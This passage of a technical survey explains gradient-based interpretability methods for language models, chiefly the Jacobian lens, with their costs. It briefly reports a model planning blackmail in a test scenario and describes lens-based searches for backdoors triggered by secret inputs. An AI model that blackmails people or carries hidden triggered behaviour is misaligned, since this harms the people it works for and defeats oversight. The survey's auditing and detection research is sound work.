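Coarse human labels can hide these problems. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image models. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on most models when the labels were boxes, but tests against precise outlines showed that much of this success arose because the box measure had reached its ceiling and could no longer distinguish good maps from vague ones. Maps can also be unstable. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) found that LeGrad highlighted different parts of an object after they rotated the picture by 5 degrees and shifted it by up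 to 20 pixels. Their own method averages over many such small movements.

### Links between words

Adding up the contributions of single words can't reveal how the words group together, because each phrase gets the sum of its words' contributions and the total is the same however the sentence is bracketed. Nayak and Timmapathini (2021), in *Using Integrated Gradients and Constituency Parse Trees to explain Linguistic Acceptability*, therefore took their trees from a separate parser. They used integrated gradients at the input embeddings to find which branches most influenced BERT's judgement of whether a sentence was grammatical. This avoids the problem of building a valid tree, but it means the gradients play no part in determining the tree's structure.

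Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, built trees from the gradients themselves. They worked with BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, after training it for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They applied integrated gradients to the attention weights, so the derivatives are true gradients. If A is the attention weight from token i to token j in one head, then

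link score = A × (average of ∂score/∂A as the layer's attention weights rise from 0 to their actual values)

They approximate the average with 20 steps. Summing over the heads gives one table of link scores per layer. The starting point, where all attention weights are zero, is artificial because the weights from a token normally add up to 1.

The tree comes from a simple procedure:

1. In each layer except the last, keep the links that score more than 0.4 times the layer's highest score.
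2. Choose as the top word the one whose links to other words have the largest total over all layers.
3. Go down through the layers, adding a link whenever it leads from a word already in the tree to one that isn't.
4. Connect BERT's classification token to every word in the tree.

Before the last step, each word has only one parent, so loops can't form. Within a layer, the procedure attaches a word to the first eligible parent in the list, even if a later one has a stronger link, instead of searching for the best tree. It drops words without a strong enough link.

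Hao and colleagues' tree for a positive film review groups the words "seldom has a movie so closely" under "has" and those about the spirit of a man and his work under "spirit". It then connects both groups to the main verb, "matched". This looks rather like grammar, but the paper shows only examples and doesn't compare its trees with human parses, so it has no F1 score to compare with the 95 or more that trained parsers reach on English.

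They tested whether the links with high scores matter to the model's predictions. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in each layer made accuracy collapse, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97 per cent. The ranking used the correct answers, so the model couldn't reach this accuracy on new text. In a more practical test, they ranked heads on 200 examples and removed 90 per cent of the heads. BERT then judged about 60 per cent of sentence pairs correctly, against about 40 per cent when they used a first-order gradient estimate to choose the heads.

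The strongest links also worked as an attack on the model. Inserting "with" and "math", which had a high link score in one example, into other sentence pairs reduced BERT's accuracy on one class from 82.87 to 0.8 per cent. The links had exposed a word pattern that BERT relied on far too much. Exposing such patterns may be more useful to someone auditing a model than a grammatical tree.

### Contacts in a protein

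Proteins offer a better check on links, because laboratories can measure the correct answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and a contact is a pair of positions that end up close together. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) used a method called the categorical Jacobian to look for contacts in one such model, ESM-2.

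This method measures the effects of actual substitutions, so it doesn't compute a true gradient, despite its name. It replaces the amino acid at each position in turn with each of the 20 possible ones, reruns the model each time, and records how the model's 20 logits change at every position. A chain of 100 amino acids takes 2,000 runs and gives 100 × 20 × 100 × 20 = 4 million numbers. Amino acids are categories with nothing in between, so a real substitution is easier to interpret than an infinitesimal change in a starting vector.

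Each pair of positions now has a 20 × 20 block of numbers. The method subtracts averages from the block, reduces it to a single score by taking the square root of the sum of its squares, and averages the scores for the two directions. Some positions respond strongly to changes anywhere, so the method then subtracts the score that the two positions' averages would predict. The pairs with the highest remaining scores are the predicted contacts. Contacts don't have to form a tree, so there is no spanning-tree step.

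A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the logit for amino acid a at position i is a sum of terms J(a, x), one for each other position, where x is the amino acid there. Replacing x with b at one position changes the logit by J(a, b) − J(a, x), which depends only on the interaction between the two positions because every other term cancels. Older statistical models of proteins have this form, and their strongest interactions often correspond to contacts, because a change at one position tends to require a matching change at its neighbour.

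Zhang and colleagues found that ESM-2 stores similar statistics. The model recovered contacts best when it was given the segments of sequence around the two positions, which suggests that it stores pairs of short patterns that tend to touch rather than computing the physics of folding.

### The strongest path through a network

Spans, regions and links are parts of the input, but Du and colleagues look for structure in the model's computation. They find the path of operations that carries the most gradient from a hidden state to the score. An ordinary gradient sums over all paths between the two, so a strong path can be hidden when another cancels it. If two paths contribute 3 and −2.9, the gradient is only 0.1. Taking the maximum instead of the sum, as in parsing, gives 3 and identifies the path that contributed it. The result is always a connected path, so it needs no threshold or repair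 step.

The slopes along each path are true gradients, taken at every operation in the network. But they can be negative, and the distributive rule that justifies the replacement then fails. Suppose two routes from a node to the score have slopes of −2 and 1. The algorithm keeps the larger slope, 1. If the step leading into the node has a slope of −3, the kept route gives −3, but the discarded one would have given 6. Using absolute values makes the search exact, and Du and colleagues mention this as a variant.

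The first test of the method used a one-layer transformer that had learned to detect whether the first number in a list appears again. Attention compares a query from one token with keys from the others, so the natural solution uses the query of the first number and the key of its repeat. The strongest paths ran through that query and that key.

They then examined a six-layer BERT on 670 sentences with a missing verb, such as one about "albums produced by this band", where the verb must agree with "albums", not "band". The score was the difference in log-probability between the correct and incorrect verb forms. In the first five layers, the strongest path from the subject mostly bypassed attention and followed the connection that carries a hidden state forward unchanged. In the last layer it went through attention, with 76 per cent of the gradient passing through the subject's keys. This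 makes sense if information about the subject has to reach the missing verb's position in that layer. The misleading noun showed the same pattern with a smaller gradient.

No human labels exist for such paths, so the evidence that they are right comes mainly from the one-layer test. Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to spread the gradient over more paths, but in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, the spread sometimes fell as difficulty rose.

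## Reading a hidden state as words with averaged gradients

The readouts so far pick out parts of the input or the network, so they can't return a word that the text doesn't contain. But a model may need such a word to reach its answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it processed this sentence. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that translates a hidden state into a ranked list of words with averaged gradients.

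### Building the lens

A gradient holds the derivatives of one number, while a Jacobian holds the derivatives of several, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Here the inputs are the entries of a hidden state at a middle layer, and the outputs are those of a hidden state at the final layer. If hidden states have 1,024 entries, the Jacobian is a table of about a million numbers.

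The lens for one layer takes three steps to build and two to use:

1. Run the model on a text and keep the hidden states.
2. For each token, differentiate the final-layer states at that position and at every later position with respect to the token's state at the chosen layer.
3. Average the resulting Jacobians over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material like the model's training data. Call the average J.
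4. On a new text, multiply the hidden state h at the chosen layer by J.
5. Treat the result as if it were a final-layer state: rescale it, multiply it by the model's output matrix W, and sort the vocabulary by the resulting probabilities.

In one line, this is

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Estimating J takes many backward passes but is done only once per model. Gurnee and colleagues usually differentiated the second-to-last layer's states, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code also skips the first 16 tokens of each text, whose hidden states have unusual statistics.

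Apart from the final rescaling, each row of W × J is the average gradient of one word's logit with respect to the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues call this row the word's lens vector. The lens therefore computes gradient × activation for the whole vocabulary at once, using gradients averaged over other texts.

### What averaging keeps and removes

Suppose one direction in the hidden states stands for spiders, and three texts use it to answer different questions. The table shows how much each word's logit rises, now or later in the text, when the state moves one unit in that direction:

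| The text asks for | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" | "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the number of legs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| what the animal spins | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| the animal's colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gradients from the first text alone would label this direction "eight". In the average, "spider" comes first because it is the only effect that all three texts share. As the average includes more questions, the other effects shrink, leaving a general tendency to produce "spider" when the context calls for it.

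Averaging also loses information. The direction does raise "eight" in the first text, and explaining that answer requires the text's own gradient. A word in the lens readout shows what the state could lead the model to say in typical contexts, which may differ from what the state is doing in the text being read.

The readout is not very sensitive to how the average is computed. Gurnee and colleagues got similar readouts when they used only the effect on the current position, used only the effect on later positions, or held attention fixed during the backward pass. Averaging over ten texts was enough to beat two older lenses on their tests, and averaging over 1,000 brought only modest further gains.

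### Two older lenses

The logit lens, from 2020, applies the output matrix directly to a middle-layer state, which is equivalent to replacing J with the identity matrix in the formula above. Hou and Castanon's layer readout used the same shortcut.

The shortcut is reasonable near the output. Each layer adds to the existing state, so the Jacobian from a state to the final state at the same position is the identity plus the remaining layers' contribution, which is usually small when few layers are left. An earlier layer may store a word in a different direction from the one the output matrix uses for it. Suppose a middle layer stores "Mars" as (0, 1), later layers turn this into (1, 0), and the output matrix maps (1, 0) to "Mars" but (0, 1) to a meaningless fragment. The logit lens returns the fragment, while multiplying by the Jacobian first gives "Mars".

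The tuned lens instead trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the resulting word probabilities match the model's final output. Training rewards it for giving the final answer as early as possible, even if the model has not yet computed it. On a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's depth). The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah".

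To compare the methods systematically, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the input nor the answer. The sets covered two-step facts, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelt words. Of the methods compared, the Jacobian lens ranked the expected words highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four.

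The ranking of the three lenses depends on whether one wants the model's eventual output or the steps before it. The tuned lens was the worst at recovering those steps, and it found almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. But it was the best at predicting the model's next word at every layer, while the Jacobian lens was the worst at this through most of the network.

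### Maps for a single relation

Averaged Jacobians had an earlier use in language models. In 2024, Hernandez and colleagues built a separate map for each relation, such as the one from a musician to an instrument, which takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, set out the formula and tested it on the open model OLMo-3-7B:

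final state ≈ β × W × s + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token, and W is the average Jacobian from that state to the final state where the model gives its answer. (This W is not the output matrix.) Rohweder and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over eight example subjects per relation. The constant b holds what the examples have in common. If β is 1, b tends to dominate and the map gives much the same answer for every subject, so β is usually set higher.

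The map for capitals reproduced the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of countries, while the map for people's fathers did so for only 7.5 per cent of people. Both figures are slightly inflated because Rohweder and colleagues chose β and the layer using the same subjects.

The Jacobian lens is computed the same way but averages over all kinds of text and drops the constant. Rohweder and colleagues also built an intermediate version, which averages Jacobians over entities of one type in the prompt "… is known for". When they first subtracted the states of other countries from the state for "Russia", this lens produced words such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". Across 28 relations, the rank it gave to the model's answer predicted how well the relation's own map worked, with a correlation of 0.74. A linear map therefore seems to work best when the subject's hidden state makes the answer prominent before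 anyone asks the question.

### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues used lens vectors to change hidden states as well as read them. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each lens vector the hidden state contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 1, 5) would become (1, 3, 5). Real lens vectors are not at right angles, so finding the two amounts takes some linear algebra.

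After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence about legs with "6" instead of "8". On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle word made the answer that fits the new word the model's first choice in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle words worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the middle word to compute the answer, rather than that the vector for "ant" already contained some "6".

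Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether lens vectors have a special role or whether any direction associated with a concept would work as well. They recorded the hidden state just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then split this vector into the best approximation they could build by adding up 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

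They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another sport. They scaled all the changes to the same size, so that the larger part had no advantage. In a second test, on 90 two-step questions, they split vectors for the unspoken middle word in the same way, using 25 lens vectors. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| What they swapped | New word among the model's top five | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
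|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| The part built from lens vectors | 59 | 61 |
| The remainder | 5 | 28 |

The remainder's small effects came mostly from later layers rebuilding the concept along the lens vectors. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant lens amounts at their original values, success fell from 5 to 0 per cent in the first test and from 28 to 6 per cent in the second.

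The first test is partly circular. Lens vectors are averaged gradients of word logits, so changing a state along them should change which words the model outputs. The second test is more convincing because the swapped word differs from the answer, and the model has to use it to produce the answer.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in several languages. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its answer to a request for a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

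The readouts can also miss information the model is using. When the model broke lines of text at a fixed width, it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts until the researchers asked for the length.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the contents of these readouts to a "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness is a small shared store that many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether language models have experiences, and the readout method doesn't depend on this comparison.

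In open models, whether a swap works depends heavily on the layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, had to give the antonym of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens returned only formatting marks for the two words. From layer 21 onwards, later tokens had already picked up the information, so changing the original word's state had no effect. For some words, the lens starts to work only after this point, so no layer allows a successful swap.

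### Two accounts of what the average selects

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as a prediction of future states. Write f(h) for the average final-layer state at the current and later positions, as a function of the middle-layer state h. One could fit a linear map from h to f(h) by least squares, choosing the map with the smallest average squared error. A theorem of Charles Stein shows that if h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the slope of that map equals the average Jacobian:

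average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) × Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. A case with one variable shows why the condition matters. Let f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h follows a standard bell curve, the average derivative is 3, and the best-fitting line also has slope 3. If h is instead either −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the line through the two points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has slope 1.

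In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues recognise this source of error, and also the error from replacing a curved function with a straight one. They found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors shrink in layers closer to the output, and suggest that this is why the lens works poorly in early layers.

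Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

length of J × v = magnitude × coherence across positions × coherence across contexts

Magnitude is the average length of the response before any averaging of the Jacobians. The Jacobians are then averaged over later positions and then over texts, and the coherence for each stage is the fraction of the length that remains after it. In the spider example, the response in each text has a length of about 2.24 and the average response has a length of 1.53, so coherence across contexts is 0.68. It would be 1 if the response were identical in every text.

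Effects also cancel when their sign changes from one position to the next. An effect of +1 on the next token, −1 on the one after, then +1 again, and so on, averages to almost zero. The lens therefore picks up slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, more strongly than information that changes with every word. Reversing the sign at every second position before averaging would recover the alternating effect, and Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for different rates of change.

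This account explains why directions with so little variance can matter so much. None of the three factors depends on variance, which measures how widely hidden states spread along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging can carry almost any share of the variance. In an artificial task with known hidden patterns, they could predict the order in which the patterns would appear in a small transformer's lens. However, their formula holds for the average of any set of Jacobians, so it shows which directions will stand out in the lens but not why a language model should use them to reason.

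An experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B fits their account. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy. Over a span of 39 layers, the averaged Jacobian generally matched the final output's top word only 2 per cent of the time, but "Italy" could be recovered after multiplying the hidden state by this Jacobian. Wang and Reid explain that over such distances most responses point in different directions for different prompts and cancel out, while a few stay consistent.

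The least-squares account is harder to test against Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons. The Jacobian lens predicts the next word badly, but the least-squares map in Yan and colleagues' argument predicts an average of many future states, not the next word. Both accounts could also be partly right, since one describes what the whole matrix approximates and the other describes which directions dominate it.

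Yan and colleagues found a practical improvement that doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, so they averaged only the largest 20 per cent. In tests on Qwen3-8B, this raised the average number of layer and token combinations where an expected word reached the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. There was no gain on two-step questions, and keeping only the top 1 per cent reduced the overall average to 16.5.

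### Clearer readouts from early layers

In roughly the first third of the layers in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the lens returns mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they do hold something and the lens misses it.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives evidence that the J-lens is at least partly a cause of the problem. The R-lens averages derivatives altered by RelP's repairs for layer normalisation, activation functions and feed-forward products, but leaves attention unchanged.

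One question asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the word "sushi", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, but the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th place. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights.

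Clearer words could still be associations that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed each lens's direction for the unspoken middle word and measured how often the model got the answer wrong. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction caused more wrong answers than removing the original lens's direction, and on most of them this held even when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. The test used just 30 questions, but it supports the view that early layers hold usable concepts that the original lens misses.

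Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens combines similar repairs with a more selective average. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate words. The weighting requires labelled examples, which the original lens doesn't need.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to search versions of Qwen3.5-4B for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They applied the lenses to the differences between the altered and original models' weights, rather than to hidden states, and read the results as words. The Jacobian lens improved the typical ranking within a layer in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely improved the combined ranking because it promoted the same irrelevant words at many layers. With the J++-lens, a word that named the backdoor reached the top ten in 11 of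 the 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise them in the list.

### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a concept that spans several tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 planned blackmail in a test scenario, the readout contained the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues' "template lens" avoids this limit. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, then averaged the hidden states at the ends of those passages and corrected for variation common to all words. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the number of tokens increased.

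In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the template lens did less well in swaps on five open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, promoting the intended answer in only 7 to 28 per cent of trials. A new method that builds the vector for a longer concept from Jacobian lens or R-lens vectors did so in 28 to 61 per cent.

Lens vectors can also be combined to track a broader idea. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the vectors of words for certainty from those of words for doubt, and uses the result to show where a model's reasoning becomes uncertain. On three reasoning models, combining this result with the spread of the model's word probabilities predicted wrong answers better than established methods did.

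None of these extensions recovers how the concepts are related. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which word depends on which. Gurnee and colleagues consider it plausible that models also store such relations, in a form the lens can't show.

### Looped transformers

Models that apply the same layers repeatedly are a further test of a lens, which may have to carry information through several repetitions. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which repeats a core of four layers (16 times in their tests).

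When Wang and Reid built Ouro's lens in the usual way, with the final state as the target, it returned only punctuation for the first three loops. With the end of the same loop as the target, it returned meaningful words from the second loop onwards. Ouro is trained to predict the next word from the state at the end of every loop. They conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and that the next loop converts them back in a way no single averaged matrix can reproduce. In Huginn, which has no such training requirement, the lens worked across about two repetitions.

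The same boundaries affect swaps and other changes to hidden states. In Ouro, each loop tends to rebuild the original content, so a change has to be repeated in every remaining loop. In Huginn, changes work only within about two repetitions of the lens's target. A blank readout at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is empty until someone has tried a lens with a nearer target.

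## What gradient readouts cost in time and memory

Building a Jacobian lens for a model with 1,024-entry hidden states takes about a million backward passes, while computing the gradient of a single score takes one. The compute required for a gradient readout therefore depends heavily on how many numbers someone needs to differentiate.

### One forward pass and one backward pass

Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. In a step y = W × x, the forward pass uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass arrives with the gradient at y, written δ, and can compute two things from it:

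gradient at the state x = Wᵀ × δ

gradient at the weights W = δ × xᵀ

Here ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Each line takes as much arithmetic as the forward step. Training needs both, which is why EleutherAI counts about 2 operations per weight and token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. A readout from a trained model doesn't change the weights and needs only the gradient at the state, so its backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as its forward pass. BERT-large has about 300 million weights in its layers, so a 20-token sentence takes roughly 12 billion operations for the forward pass and another 12 billion for the backward pass.

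Attention takes more computation to backpropagate through. It multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all of these depend on the hidden states, so the two products in the forward pass require four in the backward pass. In a model as wide as BERT-large, this adds little for short texts, because at 128 tokens these products account for about 2 per cent of the forward arithmetic. At about 6,000 tokens they account for half of it, and the backward pass takes 1.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

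*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on LessWrong, compared the backward and forward passes on GPT-2 Medium, which has the same width and number of layers as BERT-large. Without computing weight gradients, the backward pass needed 0.95 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass but took 1.30 times as long, because GPUs run the backward operations less efficiently. The backward pass can also stop at the lowest layer of interest. On the GPU tested, the backward pass took about 9 milliseconds per layer crossed, plus a fixed 5 milliseconds.

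The backward pass also needs memory, because it reuses values from the forward pass. Without a backward pass, the software can discard a layer's states as soon as the next layer is finished. With one, it keeps them until the backward pass has used them, as *Reducing Activation Recomputation* (2023) describes for training. The hidden states alone amount to

layers × tokens × width

numbers. For 20 tokens in BERT-large that is 491,520 numbers, or about 2 megabytes. For 100,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it is 66 billion numbers, or 131 gigabytes at two bytes each. The intermediate results inside each layer add several times more.

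The usual remedy is to store the states of only some layers and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Storing every tenth layer's states would reduce the 131 gigabytes to 13, plus working space for ten layers at a time, but would add about one extra forward pass.

### When the answer has many numbers

One backward pass computes gradients for every token and layer, so ranking all 480 hidden states of a 20-token sentence in BERT-large takes about as much computation as examining one state near the input. But each additional score needs its own backward pass. Explaining ten possible labels separately takes ten passes, and computing a Jacobian with 1,024 outputs takes 1,024, one per row.

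The Jacobian lens only needs averages over positions, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. One backward pass can therefore start from the same entry of the final state at all positions together and collect that entry's row of the Jacobian for every layer. Separate passes for every layer and every pair of positions would take far more compute still.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* measured 22.4 seconds per text for GPT-2 Medium on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU. The 1,000 texts that Gurnee and colleagues used would take over six hours, while 100 texts took 40 minutes. The error fell with the square root of the number of texts, so it is about three times as large with 100 texts as with 1,000. The error was also about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so matching layer 20's precision at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many texts.

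Large models require much more compute. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for a model with a width of 6,144. Each text took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Two such machines took 18.6 hours to process 250 texts, or about 300 GPU-hours.

Once the lens exists, most of the arithmetic in reading a state comes from the output matrix, which has a row for every word in the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Medium, reading one layer at every token adds about 17 per cent to the arithmetic of the forward pass, and reading all 24 layers adds about four times as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Someone watching for only 1,000 chosen words can compute the lens vectors for those words in advance, and checking them at five layers then adds less than 2 per cent.

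A method without backward passes can take less compute when there are few texts. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read a state by running it through the model's remaining layers while limiting how often information can pass between positions. With one round of attention, reading every layer of a text takes about as many forward passes as the model has layers. Fitting a Jacobian lens on 100 texts took 18 times as long on one model, and 44 times as long on another, as preparing this method and reading all the test texts with three versions of it. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the lens takes less compute only after about 12,400 texts. But the two methods measure different things, since this one follows how the model uses a state in its actual context and the lens averages over contexts.

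### Getting by with fewer passes

Many uses of a Jacobian don't require the whole matrix. Suppose it is

J = [1 2; 3 4]

with a semicolon between the rows. One backward pass from a weighted sum of the outputs gives the same weighted sum of the rows. With weights (1, 1), the result is (4, 6).

Reading a hidden state with a lens requires a Jacobian-vector product, J × v, in which the vector multiplies J on the right and combines its columns. The product gives the first-order change in all the outputs when the input moves along v. As Gu and colleagues note, software can compute it in one pass that carries derivatives forwards through the network. Where that isn't available, two rounds of backpropagation give the same result. If the output weights (a, b) are left as variables, the first round gives (a + 3b, 2a + 4b). For v = (1, 1), the dot product of this with v is 3a + 7b. The second round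 differentiates that with respect to a and b, giving (3, 7), which is J × v.

Rohweder and colleagues used this construction for their maps from a subject to an answer. Each product takes a constant number of passes, while building the full matrix takes one pass for each of the thousands of entries in a hidden state. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries and one product takes as much compute as three or four backward passes, building the full matrix takes less compute once they read more than about 1,000 to 1,400 subjects.

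Random projections help when someone does want an average of whole matrices. Choose a random list of output weights r, each +1 or −1, and run one backward pass to get the combined row rᵀ × J. Multiplying r by that row gives a rough estimate of J. For the matrix above:

- r = (1, 1) gives the row (4, 6) and the estimate [4 6; 4 6].
- r = (1, −1) gives the row (−2, −2) and the estimate [−2 −2; 2 2].

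Either estimate alone is poor, but their average is [1 2; 3 4], the exact Jacobian. In a large model, the errors don't cancel exactly after a few passes, but they average out over many random choices. The lens already averages over texts, so a few new projections per text can be enough. *jspace-lenses* offers a lens for Llama 3.1 8B made with 32 projections instead of a separate backward pass for each of the 4,096 output entries, which cuts backward passes per text 128-fold.

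*Q-WAM* (2026) used the same idea to compress a model that predicts actions, with 12 projections for each of 10,919 frames. Exact Jacobians would have required about 37 times as much computation per frame, and most of the extra precision would have made no difference after averaging.

A small set of random projections is a poor substitute for a particular Jacobian. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) shows that k random projections of a d-dimensional output preserve the Jacobian's total squared size on average, up to a factor of k/d, but it does not assume that the projected matrix shares the original's finer properties. The finished lens is also hard to compress: *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2 Medium, capturing 90 per cent of the lens's variance took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer.

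### What grad decoding costs in use

Grad decoding differentiates one score, so parsing a sentence takes one forward and one backward pass. Khalighinejad and colleagues timed it on 60,000 sentences from the random grammar with 400 rules, against direct decoding and a GPU version of CKY. The figures are sentences per second, and the batch size is the number of sentences processed together:

| Parser | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
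|---|---|---|---|
| CKY | 698 | 1,162 | 1,576 |
| Direct decoding | 1,817 | 2,132 | 2,161 |
| Grad decoding | 1,111 | 1,524 | 1,632 |

Adding a backward pass reduced parsing speed by 39 per cent at the smallest batch size and 24 per cent at the largest. The transformer's arithmetic alone would predict a 50 per cent reduction. The measured reductions were probably smaller because both parsers also spend time on other steps, such as classifying spans.

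Grad decoding is 59 per cent faster than CKY at a batch size of 32 but less than 4 per cent faster at 128. CKY also always finds the best tree, so there is little reason to replace it when the grammar is known, the sentences are short and the batches are large. The sentences tested had at most 30 words. Grad decoding should have a larger speed advantage on longer ones, because CKY's computation grows with the cube of sentence length.

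On treebank sentences, direct decoding was about twice as fast as the chart parser built on BERT (949 sentences per second against 485 in English). If computing gradients slowed decoding by the same proportion as on the random grammar, grad decoding would process roughly 580 to 720 English sentences per second, which is still faster than the chart parser.

Memory use rose only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.52 gigabytes. This increase is plausible for short sentences, because the hidden states for 128 sentences of 30 words take up about 0.14 gigabytes in a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768.

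Time and memory use stay this modest only if the transformer receives one vector per word. With a full chart as input, a sentence of T words would need about T²/2 vectors, one per span, and attention would make about T⁴/4 comparisons. Going from 20 to 40 words would raise the exact number of comparisons from 44,100 to 672,400. The backward pass works back through the same comparisons, so its running time would grow just as fast, and the number of stored states would grow with the square of the sentence length.

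### Training through a backward pass

Grad decoding takes a lot of time and memory mainly during training. Suppose the score is w × h², where w is a weight the network can learn. The gradient at h is 2wh, which is 6 if w = 1 and h = 3. If a gradient of 8 would improve the parser's output, training requires the derivative of the gradient with respect to w. This is 2h, a second derivative of the score. Double backward computes such derivatives for the whole network by treating the first backward pass as part of the calculation and backpropagating through it.

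Counting matrix products gives an estimate of the compute needed for one training step. With direct decoding, each weight matrix is used in three products, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Grad decoding uses one product in the forward pass and one in the backward pass that computes the gradients. Training must then backpropagate through both, which takes two more products for each, for a total of six. A training step should therefore take about twice as much compute as with direct decoding.

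The measured training times, in hours, are:

| Data | Direct decoding | Grad decoding |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 8 |
| Chinese | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| German | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Korean | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Random grammar, 400 rules, shared layers | 7 | 15 |

The last three rows are close to the predicted factor of two. The factors of eight for English and nine for Chinese are much too large for the extra arithmetic to explain. Khalighinejad and colleagues report that grad decoding takes longer to converge, so most of the extra time for these two languages probably went into more training steps. With grad decoding, the English parser took seven hours longer to train and was slightly worse.

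### Why fast attention gets in the way

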